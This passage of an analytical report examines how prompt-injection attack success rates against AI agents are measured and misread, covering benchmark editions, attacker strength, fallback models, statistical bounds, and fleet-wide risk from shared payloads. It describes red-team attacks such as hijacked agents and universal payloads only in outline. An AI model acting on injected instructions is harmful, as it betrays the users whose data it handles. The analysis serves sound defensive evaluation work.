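| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The formula's result is too high each time. For Opus 5, rounding could explain much of the gap, since a true rate of 0.15% would also be reported as 0.2% and would lower the formula's result to 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it changes the result by only about half a percentage point.

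The formula ignores differences between scenarios. In an invented case, 22% of scenarios are weak, with each attempt succeeding 14% of the time, and the other 78% never break. The average success rate for one attempt is 0.22 × 14%, or about 3.1%, which matches Sol's figure. Within 15 attempts, an attacker breaks a weak scenario about 90% of the time, so the average is 0.22 × 90%, or about 20%, which also matches Sol's figure. Most of the extra attempts don't raise the average because they hit either a scenario that has already broken or one that won't. Other mixtures would also fit the two figures, but all of them require successes to be concentrated in the same scenarios.

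The bunching matters more as k grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for that model on an older Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% within 10, which is close, but 99% within 100, which is far too high.

Shade's tests of Opus 5 are a more extreme case. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario, with per-attempt success rates of 0.56% in coding and 0.54% in computer use. At those rates, the formula predicts that about two thirds of the scenarios in each test would be broken. Shade actually broke about a third in coding and about one in fourteen in computer use.

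If s is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is between s and k × s, even if the attempts aren't independent. It equals s when attacks always succeed in some scenarios and never in the others. It reaches k × s only if no run of k attempts contains more than one success. For Sol, these limits are 3.1% and 46.5%, and the measured rate is 20.0%.

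An agent's risk can be far higher than the measured average, even when that average is lower than the formula's figure. In the invented case, the average risk from a persistent attacker is 20%, but an agent whose job resembles a weak scenario faces 90%, and an agent doing other work faces almost none. The average depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks, so a deployer should ask for results on the scenarios closest to the planned use. The formula can also underestimate the risk when an attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

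### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains two results that seem hard to reconcile. On an internal test of indirect injections, the model resisted 99.79% of the time, averaged over queries, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a later edition of the Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,810 attacks, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time.

Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. Resisting 99.79% of queries means failing on 0.21% of single attempts, while the 8.5% figure allows 15 attempts. But this can't explain the whole difference. The success rate within 15 attempts is never more than 15 times the single-attempt rate, so Astra's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan attacks must have been at least 8.5% / 15, or 0.57%, which is nearly three times the internal figure.

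The rest of the difference must come from the tests. The attacks in the internal test come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker of the kind OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injections. A model will probably do better on attacks that resemble those it was trained on. Gray Swan's attacks come from people competing for prizes, and the company kept attacks that had already worked. The scenarios also differ, and the safeguards may too, since OpenAI states that the Gray Swan test used a version of the model with safeguards enabled but doesn't say whether the internal test did. Both scores can be accurate, but neither can be converted into the other.

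The contest data show how strongly an attack success rate depends on the choice of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran all of them against every model. The success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.5% in the contest to 2.5%, and the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 8.5% to 45%. The models were unchanged, but the new set contained only attacks that had already worked at least once.

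The success rate also depends on which model the attacks first worked on. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. A tester who gathers attacks from weak models will therefore make strong models look almost immune to attack.

### One benchmark, two editions

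Scores from two editions of the same benchmark can't be safely compared either. The later Gray Swan edition added nine scenarios and several hundred attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in late summer 2026, gives results on 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, nearly the same set that OpenAI used. The figures below are for success within 15 attempts.

| Model | First edition | Later edition |
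|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |

A reader in September who compared Astra's new 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% from July would have concluded that Astra was about four times as vulnerable. When both are measured on the later edition, the ratio is less than two. Comparing Astra with its predecessor across editions would understate the improvement, showing a drop from 20.0% to 8.5% when the drop on the same attacks was from 27.0% to 8.5%.

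Even within one edition, the models' scores are only loosely comparable. Anthropic's models ran without protections specific to injection, but with general classifiers that block dangerous topics. Competitors' models ran through their public services, which may include their own protections. The contest also distorts the scores, because participants tailored attacks to the models they attacked directly, and those models score worse as a result. Anthropic therefore left them out of its later comparison.

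Attack success rates also differ widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. Fable 5.1's average of 1.0% combines rates of 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when the agent called other tools. A company that wants an agent to operate a booking screen should base its plans on the 4.1% rate.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, whose *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September, reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November, so the Fable 5.1 scores already describe a previous version. They aren't a reliable guide to Fable 5.2, given how much Opus 5's scores changed within a few months.

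### The same scenarios with a stronger attacker

The largest of those changes came from using a stronger attacker. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against Opus 5. For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same scenarios, again with 200 attempts per scenario. These are the results for Opus 5 with "thinking" on, meaning that the model reasons at length before it acts.

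| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker, July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Original attacker, rerun in late summer | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, probes on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Anthropic reasonably regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, since the attacker optimised its attacks on the same scenarios used to test it. A real attacker seldom knows the target's set-up so well, and each failed attempt raises the risk of being noticed. The 90.93% figure therefore does not predict what would happen to an ordinary user of Opus 5.

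The 0.56% figure measured how well attacks developed against older models carried over to a new one. Treating it as a forecast is the more serious error when setting a release threshold, because the later result shows that far better attacks existed for the same tasks. A deployer who had required fewer than 1% of attempts to succeed would have passed Opus 5 in July and rejected it a few months later, when the success rate was ninety times that limit.

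The metrics also diverge in the last row of the table. Probes cut the attempt-level rate from 91% to 18% but left the scenario-level rate at 100%, because an attacker with 200 tries can still expect to succeed at least once at the lower rate. Probes would help much more against an attacker who gets only one or two tries before an alarm goes off.

### Which system took the test

The rate rose almost fivefold in the rerun in the second row of that table, even though the attacker was the same. A likely cause is that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 57% of the requests that got a valid response. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, and when the cybersecurity classifier is triggered, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Opus 5. In July, the original attacker had succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of attempts.

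This substitution can reverse a ranking. The original attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. All of Fable 5.1's failures in the stronger test happened when Opus 4.8 was answering for it, and none happened in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That result is encouraging, but the classifier had let those requests through, so the attacks in them may have been different from the rest.

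A release threshold applies to the whole system. If customers' requests fall back to Opus 4.8, the relevant result for that attacker is therefore 56.87%, however well the newer model does alone. A deployer with a different arrangement, such as access without the cybersecurity classifier, can't use this figure.

Settings can also differ from their labels. Gray Swan discovered that runs marked "without thinking" in earlier tests of the Claude 5 models had let the model think, because a default had changed. The correction raised the published computer-use rate for Opus 5 without thinking from 0.39% to 3.57%. The rate with thinking fell from 0.54% to 0.18% between the two cards, or from 15 successes to 5, again all in a single broken scenario. With so few successes, one vulnerable task can change the rate by a factor of three.

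News coverage tends to report one configuration and omit the rest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test in which attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. A month earlier, VentureBeat had led with the finding that 31% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards. VentureBeat also compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose about prompt injection and found that they differ on many points, including whether they test the model on its own or only the guardrails around it.

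## How much testing does a very low failure rate need?

To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 attack in 100,000 succeeds, a tester needs to run about 300,000 independent attacks and see none succeed. This number comes from the rule of three, a statistical shortcut.

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks all fail is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a result would occur only 5% of the time:

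(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n.

The true rate may be far below this bound, or even zero. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 if one attack succeeds and 6.30 if two do. The table gives the rounded number of independent attacks that each claim requires.

| Claim about the success rate | No successes | One success | Two successes |
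|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.74 billion | 6.3 billion |

Passing such a test is harder than meeting the target. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 attacks without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, an agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 million. A deployer who requires zero failures will therefore reject many agents that meet the target.

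For comparison, the Gray Swan contest had about 21,000 attack attempts per model. Even if a model had resisted all of them, the results could have supported an upper bound of only about 1 in 7,000 on its failure rate.

### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

The headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based injection is based on a much smaller test. Anthropic ran 129 scenarios, with 10 attempts at each, while auto mode was on. Auto mode combines probes on incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. No attack succeeded.

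The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 / 129, or about 2.3%, on the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed in a new scenario chosen in the same way. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts instead gives a bound of 0.23% per attempt, but that bound is valid only if the attempts were independent.

The attempts were not independent. In the same test without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, or about 48 of 1,290. If the attempts had been independent, attacks would have succeeded in about 40 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 11. Once an attack had worked in a scenario, further attempts there were much more likely to work too.

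Without the independence assumption, the bound per attempt is also 2.3%. In the worst case, each scenario either fails every time or never fails, so ten attempts at it give no more information than one. Anthropic also ran the test with the model's "thinking" switched off and again saw no successes, but that run reused the same 129 scenarios, so it doesn't add 129 new ones to the sample.

With the same safeguards, the older Opus 4.8 failed in one of the 129 scenarios. Its upper bound is about 3.6%, against 2.3% for Opus 5. A difference of one scenario is too small to show that the newer model is safer in this configuration. The evidence of improvement comes from the runs without safeguards, where the number of broken scenarios fell from 81 to 11.

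### Why more attempts on the same scenarios add little

Survey statisticians have a formula for samples that come in clusters. Let N be the number of scenarios, m the number of attempts at each, and ρ the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario. If ρ is 0 the attempts are independent, and if ρ is 1 they all turn out the same way. The test then carries about as much information on the average success rate as this many independent attempts:

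effective attempts = N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

The browser results without safeguards imply that ρ was at least 0.36. This minimum assumes that the 48 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the 11 broken scenarios, since any other spread gives a higher value. The 1,290 attempts were therefore equivalent to at most about 300 independent ones. Making 200 attempts per scenario instead of 10 would have produced 25,800 attempts, equivalent to only about 355 independent ones. No number of repeats could have raised this figure above N / ρ, or about 360, whereas doubling the number of scenarios would have doubled it.

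With auto mode on, no attempts succeeded, so ρ can't be calculated. If ρ was also about 0.36, the bound per attempt would be roughly 1%, between the extremes of 0.23% and 2.3%.

Ignoring clusters can produce a wrong bound. In the computer-use test of Opus 5 described earlier, all 15 successes fell in one of 14 scenarios. If Anthropic had left that scenario out, it would have recorded 2,600 attempts with no successes, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.12%, below the 0.54% measured in the full test. Counting the 13 remaining scenarios instead of the attempts gives an upper bound of about 21%, which is consistent with the full test but too loose to be of much use.

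*PACE* (2026), which presents a defence for agents that use tools, uses resampling to handle clusters of attacks that share a task. Its analysis redraws whole tasks at random, keeps all the attacks on each, and recalculates the attack success rate many times to see how much it varies. This works well when some attacks succeed, but if none do, every redraw also has a success rate of zero, and the method would wrongly give an uncertainty of zero. The tester then has to use a bound calculated from the number of scenarios.

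Repeated attempts show what an attacker with several tries could achieve, and they can expose an attack that works only occasionally. But after the first few, they add little information about how a model usually responds to one input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined how consistently language models refuse harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, a single response to a request matched the majority verdict of 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95% of the time. An attacker needs only one success, so a security test should use more than three responses per request. But even 20 responses to one request give no information about a request that the tester never thought of.

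### What safety engineers concluded about testing

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear software faced the same testing problem in the early 1990s. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a program allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would fail about once in ten billion hours, so a test of one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would take 114 years.

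Butler and Finelli examined one way around this, which is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate. For six programs with published test records, they calculated how long it would take to find the last bug that had to be fixed before the extrapolated rate met the target. The results ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continued. Progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

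Redundancy looks more promising, but engineers would have to show that the redundant versions fail independently. Suppose separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote on every output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Joint failures are as rare as the system failures that would take too long to observe, so a test long enough to rule them out is also infeasible. Where researchers could measure joint failures, they found more than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs, and joint failures far exceeded the prediction. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others and tend to defeat several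 versions at once.

Anthropic makes a similar assumption about auto mode. Its system card states that the two layers "fail independently" because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. This does force an attacker to get past both, but an attack that makes a harmful action look like a normal part of the task might deceive both for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer misses 1% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 gets through. If instead 1 in 500 defeats both layers, twenty times as many attacks get through, yet a test with 129 independent attacks would still have a 77% chance of showing no successes.

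Littlewood and Strigini also express the limits of testing as a bet. If all someone knows about a system is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. The same reasoning applies to separate trials. If the only evidence is 129 scenarios without a failure, the odds of getting through another 129 of the same kind without one are also about even.

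Anyone who wants much better odds needs other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered the developer's record with similar products, analysis of the design, and mathematical proof. Each can add some confidence, but they concluded that even all three combined fell well short of the strictest requirements.

Certifiers still had to decide whether aircraft could fly. The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical requirement for software errors and relied on good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was not enough, since following good practice doesn't establish that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that no program has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear industry guidelines, for example, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000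 demands. Separate protection had to provide the rest of the safety margin.

They also recommended putting critical functions into small, separate subsystems that people can analyse. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) took a similar approach at NASA in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*. They preferred techniques that engineers can describe completely in mathematics over more powerful ones that engineers can assess only by simulation and testing. Language models belong to the second group.

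Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The doubts were now about whether the test set-up is faithful to real use and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also denied ever having set a universal limit such as 1 in 10,000. How strong a claim one can support, and with how much confidence, depends on the system and the evidence.

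A developer could therefore test for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 attacks, unlike a rate of one failure in a billion hours, by running 300,000 automated attacks. But the older argument also assumed that test inputs could represent the inputs in use, at least for a known environment, and an attacker has every reason to send inputs that differ from those tested.

### Forecasting from the worst cases observed

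A count of successful attacks doesn't show how likely each attack was to succeed. Two attacks may both fail in a test even though one would work once in a thousand runs and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to forecast failures that a test is too small to show.

They start with the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a model given that query will produce the unwanted behaviour. For a specific piece of text, they can calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, without running it millions of times. They then look at the highest values in the test set and extrapolate to a larger number of queries. If q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that, for large n,

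−log q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest values.

An invented example shows how fast the worst case can grow. Suppose the best 1 in 100 of a tester's attacks work at least once in a million (10^6) runs, and the best 1 in 1,000 work at least once in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the best 1 in 100 and the best 1 in 1,000. If it falls by a third again at each further tenfold step, the best attack in 10,000 will work about once in 460 runs, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester with only 1,000 attacks would probably have seen none succeed.

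The main experiments used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst query were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. This is an advantage for release decisions, because underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. Still, a forecast that just meets a target doesn't give much assurance, because with an error of a factor of ten, a forecast risk of 1 in 100,000 could actually be 1 in 10,000.

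Applying the method to agents would take more work. A hijacked agent may reach the same harmful result through many sequences of actions, so a tester would have to estimate each attack's success probability by running it repeatedly. Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, taking 100 responses to each query, or 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced any harmful response. The forecasts remained fairly accurate. In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode, however, none of the ten attempts at each scenario succeeded, leaving no values to extrapolate from.

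The method's accuracy matters less here than its assumption that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, and they point out that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. Their largest deployments were a thousand times the size of the test sets, and no one has checked the forecasts against billions of real queries. A deployer can therefore use the method to forecast the results of many more attacks of a familiar kind, but not to anticipate a new kind.

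### A bound covers only attacks like those tested

A public challenge in 2026 illustrates this limit. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 an email address, a file of secrets and a short set of security instructions, then invited strangers to make it leak the file. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody obtained the secret.

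The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, for 6,000 independent attempts. Counting people instead of emails raises the bound to 0.15%. Neither bound would apply to other assistants, because the challenge had only one assistant, one set of instructions and one secret. In the terms used for the browser test, it was a single scenario, and one scenario with no successful attacks is almost no evidence of how many others would break.

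The attempts weren't independent either, as *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) shows in its account of the first 4,000 emails. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks the assistant began skipping emails that looked like further attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An assistant in normal use would receive a rare attack among thousands of harmless messages, with no such warning.

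Most of the emails were also one-off attempts. Irarrázaval thought that a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. He also noted that disguised requests, such as fake support tickets, had come closer to working than blunt commands. The challenge is good evidence that a capable model with simple instructions can resist many casual attackers. Willison sees the result as a sign of real progress, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

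The 6,000 attempts cost about $500 in model usage, so 300,000 would cost roughly $25,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But more emails would not have settled the matter without attacks and scenarios different enough from one another to count as separate evidence, which are harder to get. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a coding agent that scored 0% in a commissioned test and later failed most runs of a small targeted test.

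A bound should therefore come with a description of what it covers. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) likewise insists on explicit claims, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For Opus 5, an explicit claim at 95% confidence would be that, with auto mode on, attackers like Anthropic's testers would succeed in fewer than 2.3% of browser scenarios like the 129 tested, given ten attempts at each.

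## How do attack frequency and attack success combine into a reliability target?

An organisation can estimate how many times a year attackers will hijack its agents by multiplying three numbers: the inputs the agents read in a year, the share of those inputs that are attacks, and the share of attacks that succeed. It can also work backwards from the number of incidents it will tolerate to set a release threshold. In the example below, a company of 10,000 people that accepts one serious incident in ten years needs an agent that fails against at most 1 attack in 25,000.

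### The formula

Let N be the number of inputs the agents read in a year. Then

expected compromises per year = N × b × s.

N × b is the number of attacks. The units of b and s must match, so if b is a share of messages, s must be the success rate per message and not, say, the rate within 15 attempts.

If a detector screens the inputs, let m be the share of attacks it misses and a the share of those missed attacks that succeed. The success rate over all attacks sent is then s = m × a. A tester can also measure s directly by attacking the agent with its detector switched on. Multiplying that result by m would count the detector twice. In the invented table near the start, where m is 10%, a is 20% and s is 2%, this mistake would give 0.2 compromises instead of 2.

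Measuring the agent and detector together is safer than combining separate tests, because the attacks a detector misses aren't a random selection. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking on, probes cut the attempt-level attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding (a 70% reduction), but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use (28%). A deployer who applied the coding reduction to computer use would expect less than half the measured rate of successful attacks. The success rate also depends on the version of the safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.5 in the Chrome extension, Anthropic measured 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with an improved set.

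Multiplying by L, the average loss per compromise, gives the expected loss:

expected loss per year = N × b × s × L.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula banks use to estimate loan losses. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults, the share of the debt it won't recover and the amount outstanding. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how many accounts, records or dollars the action can reach. Severity depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. If staff notice half of all fraudulent payments in time and the bank can reverse 60% of those, the average loss falls by 30%. Nobody can recall a leaked document, so there is no similar reduction for leaks.

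### A company with 10,000 mail assistants

Suppose an assistant reads every message sent to 10,000 staff, who each receive 100 messages a day over 250 working days, and 1 in 100,000 of those messages is an attack. These numbers are all illustrative, including the attack rate, because nobody has published a real one for email.

10,000 × 100 × 250 = 250 million messages a year

250 million × 1/100,000 = 2,500 attacks

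2,500 × 0.2% = 5 compromises, or 2,500 × 2% = 50 compromises

The lower success rate matches the single-attempt result for Claude Opus 5 on the first edition of the Gray Swan benchmark. The higher rate would fit an agent less resistant than Opus 5 but somewhat more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 3.1%. Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts, but that is the share of attackers who succeed at least once, not the share of messages that succeed. If about 167 attackers had sent the 2,500 messages, 15 each, about three of them would have succeeded. For 50 to succeed, 2,500 attackers would each have to send 15 messages.

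Now suppose the company's worst fear is that an assistant will forward an entire mailbox to a stranger, and that it will accept one such incident in ten years, or 0.1 a year. The highest success rate it can allow is

0.1 / 2,500 = 0.004%,

which is a fiftieth of the 0.2% rate.

Strictly, this limit applies only to attacks that end in a forwarded mailbox. But an attacker who controls the assistant also chooses what to ask for, so the company should assume that every successful attack will do the worst damage the assistant's permissions allow, rather than relax the limit in the hope that most will do less.

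### From a tolerable number of incidents to a release threshold

If T is the number of incidents a deployer will tolerate in a year, the formula becomes

s ≤ T / (N × b).

The table applies it to the same 250 million messages. The last column, calculated with the rule of three, gives the number of independent attacks that would all have to fail in a test to support the one-in-ten-years threshold at 95% confidence.

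| Base rate per message | Attacks a year | Compromises at s = 0.2% | Highest s for one incident a year | Highest s for one in ten years | Attacks to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 7,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,500 | 5 | 0.04% | 0.004% | 75,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25,000 | 50 | 0.004% | 0.0004% | 750,000 |

The threshold tightens in proportion to the base rate, b. An agent with a 0.2% attack success rate would meet the one-a-year limit in the top row but miss it by a factor of 50 in the bottom row. A deployer who knows b only to within a factor of ten in either direction can't tell which row applies. Planning for the middle row is risky because, if b turns out to be 1 in 10,000, an agent that only just met the one-in-ten-years limit will average one incident a year. Planning for the bottom row requires ten times as much testing and may exclude an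 agent that would have been good enough. I would still plan for the bottom row where the harm is irreversible, especially as attackers can raise b after release.

An expected number of incidents isn't the same as the chance of having one. Write λ for N × b × s. If attacks succeed independently and each has only a small chance, the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, and

chance of at least one incident = 1 − e^(−λ).

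With five expected compromises a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 99.3%. At the one-in-ten-years threshold, λ is 0.1 and the chance is 9.5%. Over a decade λ is 1, so the chance of at least one incident is 63%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. A board that approves "one incident in ten years" may not realize that a decade without incidents is only 37% likely. To raise that to 95%, the company would need a ten-year λ of about 0.05, which lowers the limit on s to roughly 0.0002%, or 1 attack in 500,000.

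### One user and ten million users

If the assistant's base rate of attacks stays the same and 0.2% of attacks succeed, the total number of successful attacks still varies widely with how many people use it.

| | Attacks a year | Expected compromises | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 staff | 2,500 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 million users | 2.5 million | 5,000 | almost 100% |

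One person can expect a compromise about once in 2,000 years and may reasonably accept that risk in return for help with the mail. Across all its users, though, the provider would see about 14 compromises a day. To have no more than one a year, the provider would need an attack success rate of 0.00004%, and demonstrating that rate would take a test of 7.5 million independent attacks.

A larger fleet requires a safer agent only if the target limits total losses. The aviation target above limits catastrophic errors per flight hour, so the permitted total rises with hours flown. A per-user limit makes sense when each loss falls on one user, that user understands the risk, and the losses are unrelated. The total matters to anyone who bears all the losses, such as an insurer or an employer whose staff handle its customers' data.

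Nagaraj and Lee show how a per-session risk limit that sounds strict can permit many catastrophes. In their simulation, human review reduces the chance of an irreversible catastrophe to about 6.6 in 10,000 per session. This would satisfy a limit of 1 in 1,000, but at a million sessions a year it means about 660 catastrophes. They conclude that no per-session probability limit is a meaningful safeguard at realistic volumes, and that designers should make the catastrophic action impossible. Their parameters are invented, and the conclusion is too strong for a small deployment. At 100 sessions a year, the same rate would produce about one catastrophe every 15 years, which some organisations might accept for some harms.

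*AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents in working software environments, also treats scale as the central problem with indirect injection. It attributes the threat more to attacks that persist and spread with little effort than to any single attempt succeeding.

### One payload that works everywhere

The Poisson formula assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently. This assumption is badly wrong when thousands of people use the same model with the same instructions and receive the same attack.

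Consider two hypothetical situations for the company with 10,000 assistants. In the first, 2,500 unrelated attacks arrive each year, each with a 0.2% chance of success. In the second, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year that somebody finds a payload that works on every assistant and sends it to all the staff, and otherwise nothing happens.

| | Unrelated attacks | One shared payload |
|---|---|---|
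| Expected compromises a year | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 99.3% | 0.05% |
| 99th-percentile year | 11 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | about 12 | 500 |
| Largest possible year | 2,500, but over 15 is very rare | 10,000 |

The expected number is the same in both. With a shared payload, however, the company would have a 99.5% chance of recording no compromises in ten years, and might conclude that its assistants were safe. The shared payload would also look safer under a limit on the 99th-percentile year, because the disaster is too rare to affect that percentile. The average of the worst 1% of years, called expected shortfall, does include the disaster. Nagaraj and Lee found a similar gap in their simulation of a single agent without safeguards, where the 99th-percentile loss was about $17,000 and the average of the worst 1% was about $166,000.

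They also prove that a larger fleet doesn't dilute a shared failure. In simplified form, each agent's loss is its own random part, with mean μ, plus a common shock that costs M per agent and occurs with probability p. As the fleet grows, the agents' own parts average out, and the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of cases approaches

M × p / 0.01 + μ,

provided that p is no more than 1%. The size of the fleet doesn't appear in the formula. For a service with ten million users, unrelated attacks would produce an average of about 5,200 compromises in the worst 1% of years, only 4% above the expected 5,000. A shared payload with the same expected total would produce an average of 500,000.

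The Gray Swan contest suggests that shared payloads are a realistic concern. One participant wrote every version of the fake control-panel attack that worked so widely. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded against Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded against the same model again. The average success rate therefore applies to an attacker who is still searching for an attack that works. Once one has worked, people who receive copies of it may face a 50% or higher chance of compromise, even if the model's average is 0.5%.

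Shared documents can have the same effect without any copying. If an attacker plants a payload in one file that all the staff ask their assistants to summarise, that file accounts for 10,000 of the inputs in N.

Using several models may help less than expected, because the contest attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on the others too. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that AI traders in simulated financial markets failed together, and that adding models from more providers did not address the main cause. This result is only suggestive here, because those traders faced misleading information rather than injections. Having a second agent check the first has a similar weakness if both run on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one adversarial prompt can then mislead both, and that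 their agreement can make the wrong answer look reliable.

Insurers face this problem across all their customers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose a premium based on severity, probability and usage, with an extra charge for losses that hit many policyholders at once. They estimate that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price a provider failure that affects many customers at once.

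So far, such attacks have not caused a major loss. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated universal attacks only as proofs of concept, although they also cite a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. They also say that providers patch quickly and that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A backup helps more in an outage than in an attack, because a hijacked agent keeps running and nothing prompts the switch. Patching helps more against attacks, because one fix can protect every user of a shared system. If the payload reached the 10,000 assistants evenly over ten hours and the provider blocked it after the first hour, about 1,000 would be compromised, but the fix would come too late if the payload reached them all in the same minute.

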